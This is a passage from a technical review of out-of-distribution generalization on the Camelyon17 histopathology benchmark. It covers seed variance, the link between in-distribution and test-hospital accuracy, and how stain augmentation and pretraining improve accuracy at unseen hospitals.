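They trained DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image network, from scratch for five epochs. They chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point by accuracy on images from the fourth hospital. The table gives the mean over ten seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Fifth hospital (test) | Fourth hospital (validation) | Training hospitals |
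|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| **Group DRO** | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| **IRM** | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| **CORAL** | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

Group DRO, IRM and CORAL all scored below ERM on the test hospital. ERM's lead over Group DRO is 1.9 points, less than its standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. The 6.1-point lead over IRM is about 1.9 standard errors and could also be due to chance. The 10.8-point lead over CORAL is more than three standard errors and is much harder to attribute to chance.

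CORAL had the highest accuracy at the training hospitals and tied for the highest at the fourth hospital, but was clearly the worst at the fifth. A researcher who used the fourth hospital to choose between the four methods would have preferred CORAL or IRM to ERM, and test accuracy would have been 6 to 11 points lower. Accuracy at one unseen hospital did not reliably predict accuracy at another. Part of the gap between the two hospitals comes from early stopping, which selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital.

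The comparison doesn't fully test CORAL and IRM. For both, the hyperparameter search selected the weakest penalty it tried, because enforcing similarity between hospitals more strongly didn't improve accuracy at the fourth hospital. Koh and colleagues also point out that CORAL's inventors designed it for a different problem, in which unlabelled images from the target domain are available during training.

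Group DRO's result is easier to understand, because the method can only reweight the training hospitals, and the score is measured on a different hospital.

### Adding one slide from the test hospital

The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% might simply mean that tumours are harder to recognize in the test hospital's slides. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set and tested ERM on the other nine. The slide held roughly 5,100 patches, about 6% of the test set, and enlarged the training set by less than 2%.

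Accuracy on the nine remaining slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, again averaged over ten seeds. The standard deviations were 6.3 and 9.8 points, so the gain of 11.9 points is about three standard errors. The nine slides were the same in both cases, so at least half of the 22-point gap to accuracy at the training hospitals came from what the model had not seen in training rather than from the difficulty of the slides.

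Koh and colleagues think 82.9% probably underestimates what a model could achieve with more training data from the test hospital, because only one slide was added. A different slide might have helped more or less. The experiment also doesn't identify what caused the original drop, because the added slide introduced the test hospital's stain, its scanner and tissue from one of its patients all at once.

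### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of drop in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. Their DenseNet-121 reached 96.6% accuracy on in-distribution data but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. If the lower figure belongs to the official test hospital, it is within half a standard deviation of the ERM result from Koh and colleagues.

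They also report that the model's average prediction at the held-out hospitals was 0.339, although half of the patches contained tumour. If that average is the share of patches that the model labelled as tumour, at least about three quarters of its errors were missed tumours. The invented example with the paler stain has the same pattern, but other differences between the hospitals could also produce it.

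Vadlamani and colleagues propose a general way to estimate a quantity in a new setting by combining the predictions of a model trained elsewhere with a small number of hand-labelled examples. They tested it on several datasets, including Camelyon17, where the quantity is the share of patches that contain tumour. When they used the model's predictions without adapting them, the estimate was sometimes less accurate than one based on the hand-labelled patches alone. Adapting the predictions with the same labelled patches made the estimates clearly more accurate. A small amount of labelled data from the new hospital also helped considerably in the added-slide experiment.

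Performance also drops for other networks. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained two ResNets, a VGG-19 and a vision transformer using the WILDS split. AUROC fell by 7% on average at the held-out hospital. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal patch.

That is a much smaller drop than DenseNet-121's drop in accuracy, but the two measures respond to different errors. If every score at a new hospital shifts down by the same amount, accuracy can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same, because tumour patches still rank above normal ones. A badly placed threshold may therefore explain part of the lost accuracy, but the networks also differ, and Kuhn and Buettner did not test this.

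## Run-to-run variation on Camelyon17 and what accuracy at the training hospitals predicts

ERM's ten training runs, which differed only in their seeds, averaged 70.3% accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs differ by about 7 points on average, and the best of ten scores about 20 points higher than the worst. A researcher who reported only the best of ten runs would report an accuracy of about 80%.

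Koh and colleagues plotted each run's accuracy at the fourth hospital, used for validation, against its accuracy at the fifth, used for testing. Accuracy varied far more at the test hospital, partly because early stopping hides some of the variation at the validation hospital. Some runs did well at both the training hospitals and the test hospital, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. They ask for ten seeds with every Camelyon17 submission to the WILDS leaderboard, instead of the three required for other datasets.

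### Why the seed matters so much

The choice of seed makes almost no difference to accuracy at the training hospitals. When Koh and colleagues selected models by that accuracy, the ten runs averaged 98.7% there, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 4.9 points at the test hospital. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data about equally well and the seed affects which one a run ends up with.

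Adding a second feature to the earlier example of a model that judges patches by darkness shows how this can happen. Suppose the model also scores the shape of the cell nuclei, and combines the two scores using a weight w:

score = w × darkness + (1 − w) × shape

At the training hospitals, normal patches again average 40 and tumour patches 60, now on both the darkness and shape scales. The threshold for tumour is still 50, and the combined score has a standard deviation of 5 within each class. Every weight between 0 and 1 gives the same accuracy, so the training data provide no basis for choosing one over another. A new hospital's paler stain lowers every darkness score by 15 but leaves shape scores unchanged.

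| Weight on darkness | Training hospitals | New hospital: tumour patches | New hospital: normal patches | New hospital: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 97.7% | 91.9% | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| **0.8** | 97.7% | 34.5% | almost 100% | 67.2% |

Two seeds that lead to these two weights would produce models whose accuracy is identical at the training hospitals but differs by more than 28 points at the new one.

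### Selecting models at the training hospitals or at the fourth hospital

Koh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ERM's hyperparameters. The standard deviations over ten seeds are in brackets.

| Data used for selection | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Training hospitals** | 98.7% (0.1) | 65.8% (4.9) |
| **Fourth hospital** | 93.2% (5.2) | 70.3% (6.4) |

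Selecting on the fourth hospital raised test accuracy by 4.5 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points if the runs are independent, so the gain could be due to chance. On the other five datasets in the comparison, the two selection methods gave nearly the same out-of-distribution score.

However, accuracy at the training hospitals fell by 5.5 points, and the method needs labelled patches from an extra hospital. It also did not make the runs more consistent at the test hospital.

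### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a new method is truly 3 points better than ERM at the test hospital, and both methods have a standard deviation of 6.4 points between seeds. The usual approximation for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The result is about 72 runs per method, or 144 in total.

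| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better method has the lower average | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 5.2 points | 28% | about 7% |
| **10** | 2.9 points | 15% | about 17% |
| **30** | 1.7 points | 3% | about 43% |
| **72** | 1.1 points | 0.2% | about 80% |

With ten seeds, a comparison would miss a real 3-point gain about five times out of six and could reliably detect only gains of 8 points or more. If both methods varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, 18 runs of each would be enough to reliably detect a 3-point gain.

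The figure of 72 runs is rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only ten runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 4.4 to 11.7 points, which means the required number could be between 34 and 240 runs per method.

### How many independent observations the test set contains

Running more seeds gives a better estimate of a recipe's average accuracy on these test patches, but it doesn't show how accurate the recipe would be on other slides from the same hospital, because every run is tested on the same ten slides.

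If a model misreads one patch because the slide is unusually pale, it will probably misread many others from that slide. Survey statisticians handle this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of patches, m is the number of patches per slide, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two patches from the same slide. In the test set, m is about 8,505. The table covers several values of ρ for a model with an assumed accuracy of 70%.

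| Error correlation within a slide | Effective number of patches | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 85,054 | 0.2 points |
| **0.001** | about 8,950 | 0.5 points |
| **0.01** | about 990 | 1.5 points |
| **0.1** | about 100 | 4.6 points |
| **1** | 10 | 14.5 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between patches reduces their effective number by a factor of 86, and differences in slide size reduce it further. WILDS records which slide each patch came from, so a researcher could estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole slides instead of patches, although ten slides would give only a rough estimate.

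Correlated patches also magnify the differences between seeds. If one slide contributes a tenth of the patches, and a run handles that slide's colours so badly that its accuracy there falls from 90% to 50%, the run's overall accuracy falls by 4 points.

### Accuracy on the line

On many datasets, a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts its out-of-distribution accuracy well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted the two accuracies against each other. On most of the datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

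The line appears most clearly after a probit transformation, which turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for a re-created ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

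For models trained from scratch on Camelyon17, accuracy at the training hospitals only weakly predicted accuracy at the test hospital (R² = 0.40). Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Miller and colleagues then tried several changes to see what would tighten the relationship:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages over ten seeds |
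|---|---|---|
| **From scratch, to convergence** | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| **Stopped at the highest accuracy at the training hospitals** | Not listed | 0.77 |
| **Stopped at the highest accuracy at a separate validation hospital** | Not listed | 0.46 |
| **Pretrained on ImageNet** | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| **With random colour changes** | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten seeds left R² almost unchanged for models trained from scratch. Seed variation therefore can't explain all the scatter, and some architectures must be consistently better or worse at the test hospital than expected from their in-distribution accuracy. Random colour changes during training made the relationship between in-distribution and test-hospital accuracy much tighter, which suggests that colour causes much of the scatter. But this augmentation also gave every model high in-distribution accuracy, so Miller and colleagues could not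 tell whether less accurate models would follow the same line.

Stopping training when accuracy at the training hospitals was highest raised R² to 0.77, though Miller and colleagues do not settle why. A higher R² makes test accuracy more predictable but not necessarily higher. In the comparison by Koh and colleagues, selecting models by their accuracy at the training hospitals gave the lower test accuracy.

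The in-distribution data may partly explain why accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues used the WILDS in-distribution validation set, whose patches come from the same slides as the training patches. They also tested an early version of a wildlife dataset, in which some in-distribution test photographs came from the same burst as training photographs. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were much more weakly related there than in a later version that separated the photographs by date. Near-duplicates let models score highly on familiar data for reasons that don't carry over to a new source, and overlapping patches could do the same on Camelyon17.

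Miller and colleagues also tested whether similar test images could produce this kind of scatter. They trained models to tell aeroplanes from cats, then built test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a smaller number of originals. The points were widely scattered around the line when each class had only one or two originals, but the fit was much better with hundreds. Repetition in the training set mattered less, as R² was still 0.89 when the 50,000 training images came from two originals per class. The small number of test slides is therefore a plausible cause of the scatter on Camelyon17, although this experiment used ordinary photographs.

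#### When theory predicts a line

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical setting. The two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) )

where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In the new data, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. After the probit transformation, the new accuracy is

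(α/γ) × (transformed old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the shift. In high dimensions, a shift in a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so this term nearly vanishes and all the models fall close to the line.

A change of stain is unlikely to be in a random direction, because the models may well use colour. In the example with darkness and shape, the second term would be large for the model with a weight of 0.8 and small for the one with a weight of 0.2. The two models would then lie at very different distances from any line, despite having identical in-distribution accuracy.

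### Higher accuracy at the training hospitals, lower accuracy elsewhere

A weak relationship still leaves open whether gains at the training hospitals can actively hurt. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the creators of WILDS had trained with different seeds:

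1. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed.
2. Retrain the last layer from random weights for between one and ten epochs, with ten different seeds. This gives 1,000 models.
3. Repeat the retraining with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features. This gives another 24,000 models.

The penalty in the third step compares gradients, which measure how strongly each classifier's output responds to each feature. The penalty is larger when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way.

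In nearly all of the ten networks, longer ordinary retraining was associated with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The in-distribution differences were so small that the pattern was hard to see without enlarging the plots, but it was clearer in the 24,000 more varied models. In several networks, both accuracies rose up to a point, after which out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising.

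Earlier studies had missed the trend within each network because differences between the networks hid it. Teney and colleagues reproduced their pattern by keeping only the models retrained for ten epochs and plotting all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with almost equal in-distribution accuracy and widely varying out-of-distribution accuracy.

Their explanation is that the data contain both stable and spurious features. A numerical example of the kind of model they analyse shows how both trends can appear together. Suppose there are two estimates of the same quantity. The stable estimate has an error variance of 1 everywhere. The spurious estimate has an error variance of 0.25 in the training data and 4 in the new data. If the errors are independent and the spurious estimate gets weight w, the mean squared error is

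(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × (variance of the spurious estimate)

| Weight on the spurious estimate | Error on familiar data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **0.2** | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| **0.5** | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| **0.8** | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Both errors fall as the weight increases to 0.2. Beyond that, the error on familiar data keeps falling while the error on new data rises. Training to minimize the average error leads to a weight of 0.8, which gives the lowest error on familiar data but the highest of the four weights on new data.

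The clearest evidence on Camelyon17 comes from Teney and colleagues, who used a diversity penalty to push models towards different features. Their results show that a last layer can trade accuracy at the training hospitals for accuracy at new ones, but ordinary training may cover only a small part of that range. Without the penalty, they also found inverse relationships between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. For CelebA, they cite earlier work that found some inverse cases within an overall positive trend.

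Teney and colleagues conclude that selecting models by in-distribution accuracy can exclude the models that would do best on new data. Consistent with this, when Koh and colleagues selected models by accuracy at the fourth hospital, accuracy fell at the training hospitals and rose at the test hospital, but their comparison of the two selection methods used too few seeds to be conclusive.

### Which shifts can expose a spurious feature

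On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line, even though relying on spurious features should hurt accuracy after the shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to flaws in the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change in the data to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. The central condition is that the change makes relying on the spurious correlation harmful. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

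The example with two estimates shows why a change in the spurious feature isn't enough. A model with a weight of w on the spurious estimate does worse on new data than a model that ignores it only if

new variance of the spurious estimate > (2 − w) / w

For w = 0.8, the threshold is 1.5. If the variance of the spurious estimate rises from 0.25 to 1, the model that uses the estimate still has an error of 0.68, compared with 1.00 for the model that ignores it. On a benchmark with this shift, a model would score better by relying on the spurious feature.

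Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. To find better tests, the researchers propose looking for natural events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

A strong linear relation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the test hospital would count against Camelyon17's official split as a test of robustness to spurious correlations. Miller and colleagues didn't find one in their experiments, where R² was 0.40. This doesn't prove that the split meets the conditions for such a test, because having few independent slides in the test set could lower R² even if no model relied on a spurious feature.

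### OODSelect

A strong line over a whole test set can also hide patches on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such patches in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy. For Camelyon17, they used 944 models.
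2. Record which out-of-distribution patches each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S. Give each patch a selection weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected patches as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to S.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

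They used 60% of the models to select patches, 20% to choose the settings and 20% for the final test. A correlation of −0.3 or lower counted as an inverse relationship.

#### Which hospitals they held out

The hospitals that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues call Hospital 4 and Hospital 5 have 129,838 and 146,722 patches. The official validation and test hospitals have 34,904 and 85,054, so Hospitals 4 and 5 must be two of the three official training hospitals. Those three have 335,996 patches in total, counting the in-distribution validation set, so the third has 59,436.

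Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state that they never trained on either hospital. But they used a different split from the official one, so their results provide no direct evidence about the official test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose for its unusual appearance. The different split may be why the correlations over all patches were so high, at 0.99 and 0.80, compared with 0.63 (an R² of 0.40) at the official test hospital, although the two studies also used different collections of models.

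#### Subsets with a negative correlation

The table shows the largest subsets that met the −0.3 threshold. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few extreme models can strongly affect it. Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected patches** | 35,000 | 60,000 |
| **Share of the hospital's patches, as listed in the study** | 25% | 40% |
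| **Pearson, selected patches** | −0.54 | −0.62 |
| **Spearman, selected patches** | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| **Pearson, random patches** | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| **Pearson, most often misclassified patches** | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that using ranks doesn't change their conclusions, but for Hospital 5 it changes the correlation from negative to positive. Models with higher in-distribution ranks still tend to do slightly better on the selected patches, so a few models with unusual accuracies probably produce the negative Pearson correlation.

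If both measures must be −0.3 or lower, the largest subsets in their results shrink to 30,000 patches at Hospital 4 and 15,000 at Hospital 5, or 23% and 10% of the patches. Models that do better at the training hospitals tend to do worse on these patches.

#### Are these subsets evidence of spurious features?

An algorithm that searches for a subset with a negative correlation will often find one, so the correlation on the models used for selection is weak evidence. Testing on separate models rules out a subset that fits only the quirks of the first group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran a check in which no family of architectures appeared in both selection and testing. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same. Their illustrated example of this check uses chest X-rays, not Camelyon17.

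They also compared the selected patches with the most often misclassified ones, to rule out general difficulty or wrong labels as the cause. A model is scored as correct on a mislabelled patch only when its prediction is wrong, so better models score lower on these patches even if they use no spurious features. At the sizes in the table, the most often misclassified patches had clearly positive correlations, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the results on the larger subsets.

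The control works less well for small subsets at Hospital 5. On the 2,500 patches that models misclassified most often, the Pearson correlation was −0.48 and the Spearman correlation was −0.74. Wrong or borderline labels could explain some of the inverse relationship there.

The balance of classes in a subset can also affect the correlation. If models with higher in-distribution accuracy label fewer patches from a new hospital as tumour, the correlation would be negative in a subset of mostly tumour patches and positive in one of mostly normal patches. The cause could then be a badly placed threshold rather than a feature that misleads the models on particular patches. This explanation is unlikely for the chest X-ray data, where 39% of images in the selected subset had no finding, compared with 38% in the full set. The same check would be useful for Camelyon17.

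Vision-language models not trained specifically for the task showed no inverse relationship: their accuracies on the in-distribution data and the selected Camelyon17 patches had a correlation of 1.00. This would make sense if the inverse pattern comes from something models learn from the training hospitals' data. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the correlation as proof of robustness, since both sets of patches may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

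The controls support the claim that higher accuracy at the training hospitals predicts lower accuracy on some large sets of patches, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. They don't identify the feature responsible, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tissue slides without detailed metadata are hard to interpret. In the preprint, they write that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the conference version they write "can be". A more direct test would be to recolour the selected patches to match the training hospitals. If the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy then improved most, their errors would be due to the stain or scanner.

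## Raising accuracy at an unseen hospital: colour augmentation, pretraining and pathology models

On the official Camelyon17 split, ERM networks trained from scratch average 65% to 70% accuracy at the test hospital. Randomly changing the stain colours during training raises that to about 90%, and fine-tuning a large network pretrained on captioned images raises it to 97%. None of the general-purpose methods in the original WILDS comparison came close to either figure.

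### Randomly changing the stain

Stain augmentation varies the colours of the training patches but leaves the shapes of the cells alone. Tellez and colleagues tested a version that works on the dyes rather than on red, green and blue:

1. Use a fixed matrix to separate each pixel's colour into amounts of hematoxylin and eosin.
2. Change each amount independently and at random, by up to about 5% in the light setting or 20% in the strong one.
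3. Convert the new amounts back into an ordinary colour image.

Colour augmentation changes a patch's shade but not its label, so a network that relies on an exact shade makes mistakes on its training data. In the invented example with darkness and shape, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on darkness both gave 97.7% accuracy at the training hospitals. Suppose augmentation shifts each patch's darkness score at random, with a standard deviation of 15. Training accuracy would fall to 95.7% for the weight of 0.2 and to 77.9% for the weight of 0.8. Training would then favour the weight of 0.2, which also does better at the new hospital.

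The table gives the AUROC of their networks, trained on Radboud's slides alone, at each of the other four hospitals. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Every row includes rotations and reflections, and the rows with brightness or stain changes also include small changes of shape, blur and noise.

| | Canisius-Wilhelmina | Rijnstate | LabPON | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
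| **No colour changes** | 0.811 (0.009) | 0.790 (0.047) | 0.563 (0.309) | 0.406 (0.375) |
| **Brightness and contrast changes** | 0.899 (0.005) | 0.741 (0.016) | 0.634 (0.100) | 0.177 (0.047) |
| **Brightness, contrast and light stain changes** | 0.952 (0.004) | 0.946 (0.009) | 0.976 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.004) |
| **Greyscale images, brightness and contrast changes** | 0.956 (0.003) | 0.935 (0.005) | 0.962 (0.003) | 0.961 (0.002) |

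An AUROC of 0.177 at Utrecht means the network usually ranked normal patches above tumour patches. Changing the threshold could not fix this ranking, so a badly placed threshold can't be the only reason models fail at new hospitals. Adding stain changes raised the AUROC to 0.968. Colour augmentation reduced performance on new slides from Radboud by less than 1%, averaged over all four of the study's tasks.

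The worst failures occurred at LabPON and Utrecht, the two hospitals with their own scanners. At Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate, which shared Radboud's scanner, AUROC stayed above 0.74 even without stain changes. This suggests that the scanner matters as well as the stain, but two hospitals in each group are too few to rule out coincidence.

The greyscale row is the most surprising, because a network given no colour information did nearly as well as the best colour network. Its mean AUROC over the four hospitals was 0.954, compared with 0.961. Colour therefore seems to add very little to shape and brightness for finding tumour in lymph nodes. Greyscale did worse on some of the other tasks that Tellez and colleagues tested, which included prostate and bowel tissue.

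Colour augmentation works only if the range of altered colours includes the new hospital's colours. Tellez and colleagues set the range by eye. A developer can't confirm that it is wide enough for a new hospital without seeing that hospital's slides.

### Making all slides look alike

Stain normalization instead converts every image to one standard appearance. A classic method estimates the colours of the two dyes on a slide, splits each pixel into amounts of those dyes, and rebuilds the image with standard dye colours. Tellez and colleagues also proposed normalizing with a neural network. They heavily distorted the colours of Radboud patches, trained the network to restore the originals, and then used it to correct slides from elsewhere.

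| | Canisius-Wilhelmina | Rijnstate | LabPON | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style-transfer normalization only** | 0.918 (0.002) | 0.926 (0.004) | 0.334 (0.133) | 0.124 (0.041) |
| **Style-transfer normalization and light stain changes** | 0.961 (0.002) | 0.952 (0.001) | 0.953 (0.004) | 0.972 (0.004) |
| **Neural-network normalization only** | 0.944 (0.003) | 0.887 (0.010) | 0.954 (0.007) | 0.959 (0.004) |

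Normalization by style transfer, which copies the colours of one image onto the content of another, failed badly at LabPON and Utrecht unless the training images also had random stain changes. The neural-network version did much better without those changes, but it was trained on artificially recoloured images, so it is partly a form of augmentation.

Across nine external test sets from all four tasks, training with light stain changes and no normalization ranked first. On Camelyon17 alone the ranking is less clear, because adding style-transfer normalization raised scores slightly at three of the four hospitals. Normalization also takes time for every new slide, from 22 minutes to more than three and a half hours for a large one, whereas augmentation adds work only during training.

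### Targeted augmentation

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose randomizing only the features that differ between domains and don't help to predict the label in new domains. In their wildlife photography example, they would randomize the exact number of trees behind an animal, which is specific to one camera, but keep the type of habitat, which helps to identify the species.

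Colour augmentation for Camelyon17 randomizes stain colour and is meant to preserve tissue features related to the stage of the cancer. Most patients at two of the training hospitals have earlier-stage disease, while nearly half of those at the third have a later stage. The argument based on cancer stage is shaky, because the challenge's organizers assembled each "patient" from several people's slides.

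Gao and colleagues also observe that stain colour is correlated with the label in the training set. This correlation could come from differences between slides or from tumour tissue absorbing the dyes differently, but not from differences between hospitals, since each has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. If tumour tissue does absorb the dyes differently, colour would be a genuine clue to the label, though the greyscale results suggest that a network loses little without it.

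Their theory concerns linear regression with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that differ between domains, and let E be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them, compared with the best possible model. Without augmentation, the expected extra error is

extra error ≥ E × (1 − D/p)

With three hospitals and the 505 such features used in the simulations, the bound is 99.4% of E. The model gains almost nothing from these features because three examples are too few to tell which of the 505 are reliable. Generic augmentations such as flips have the same bound. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once there are enough domains. But that guarantee requires at least 29 training hospitals, even if only one useful feature differs between hospitals. Camelyon17 has three, so the evidence for targeted augmentation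 there is experimental.

Gao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch 20 times with each method. They used the same learning rate throughout, and chose the other settings and the stopping point using data from the fourth hospital.

| Method | Training hospitals | Test hospital | Standard deviation between runs, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No augmentation** | 89.3% | 65.2% | 11.6 |
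| **CutMix** | 84.7% | 60.9% | 9.8 |
| **MixUp** | 86.9% | 69.4% | 9.4 |
| **RandAugment** | 94.9% | 75.3% | 7.6 |
| **LISA** | 91.0% | 73.6% | 6.3 |
| **DANN** | 86.1% | 64.5% | 8.5 |
| **CORAL** | 92.3% | 62.3% | 13.4 |
| **IRM** | 88.0% | 62.4% | 13.9 |
| **Stain colour jitter** | 96.7% | 90.5% | 4.0 |

MixUp blends pairs of images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. LISA applies either MixUp or CutMix to images of the same class from different hospitals. RandAugment applies generic image changes picked at random from a list. DANN penalizes features from which a second network can identify the hospital.

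Stain colour jitter, the dye-based augmentation described above, beat training without augmentation by 25.3 points and RandAugment by 15.2. Both gaps are more than seven standard errors, so seed variation can't explain them. Accuracy also varied less across seeds with jitter than with any other method. CORAL, IRM and DANN again did no better than ERM.

Gao and colleagues report standard errors, which are multiplied by about 4.5 to give the standard deviations in the table. Their runs without augmentation varied nearly twice as much as those of the original ERM baseline. The published figures, 65.2 (2.6) and 70.3 (6.4), make the baseline look less stable only because 2.6 is a standard error and 6.4 is a standard deviation.

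Other researchers have tried to learn the colour changes from data instead of designing them. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) redraws patches in the colours of other hospitals. With this method, tumour-detection scores (area under the precision-recall curve) varied less across unseen hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary colour augmentation and 0.22 for geometric changes. *ContriMix* swaps stain colours between patches in the same training batch, which requires no hospital labels, and reports beating competing methods on the WILDS version of Camelyon17.

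### Pretraining on ordinary images

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's image network. The table compares it with the DenseNet-121, using accuracy at the test hospital.

| | No stain jitter | Stain jitter |
|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet-121 from scratch, 20 runs** | 65.2% | 90.5% |
| **CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned, 5 runs** | 96.0% | 97.1% |

CLIP without stain augmentation was more accurate than the DenseNet-121 with it. The standard deviation of CLIP's accuracy between runs was about 0.4 points, compared with 11.6 for the DenseNet-121 without augmentation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because CLIP's network is also much larger, has a different architecture and processes the patches at a higher pixel resolution.

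Jitter raised accuracy at the unseen hospital by 25.3 points for the DenseNet-121 but only 1.1 for CLIP. That still removed more than a quarter of CLIP's remaining errors, or about 940 patches. CLIP's accuracy at the training hospitals fell from 99.5% to 99.4%, so a researcher selecting models by in-distribution accuracy would have rejected jitter.

How a network is fine-tuned may also matter, but these results come from a single recipe with settings based on earlier work. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, retraining the last layer for longer tended to lower accuracy at new hospitals, although their networks had not been pretrained on ordinary images. Model selection is still difficult with pretraining, since Miller and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy at the training and test hospitals among ImageNet-pretrained networks.

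Models can also train on unlabelled tissue. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about three million unlabelled patches to Camelyon17, including 600,030 from the test hospital that are not in the test set. Camelyon17 was one of only two datasets on which methods using such data clearly succeeded. Those methods relied heavily on augmentation, so the unlabelled data doesn't explain all of the improvement. Also, if a model trains on patches from the test hospital, even without labels, its test accuracy no longer measures performance at an unseen hospital.

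### Two leaderboard tracks

Koh and colleagues expected colour augmentation and pretraining to obscure differences between training algorithms. They planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17. The first requires networks to start from random weights and bans colour-specific techniques such as colour augmentation. The second allows pretraining, colour augmentation and other methods designed for stain variation.

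Comparing scores from different tracks can make a weak method look strong. Suppose a new debiasing method uses stain jitter and scores 92%. That is almost 22 points above the original ERM baseline but only 1.5 points above jitter alone. If both methods had jitter's standard deviation of 4.0 points, reliably detecting that 1.5-point gain would take about 110 runs of each. If the method instead started from CLIP, 92% would be 4 points below ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP.

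Some published methods combine a general training algorithm with colour augmentation. For example, *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) uses stain jitter to create the extra examples that its training method needs for Camelyon17. The fair baseline for such a method is stain jitter without the new algorithm.

RandAugment is a general-purpose method, but its standard operations include changes of colour and contrast. Its 10-point gain over training without augmentation may therefore come partly from the same source as the gain from jitter.

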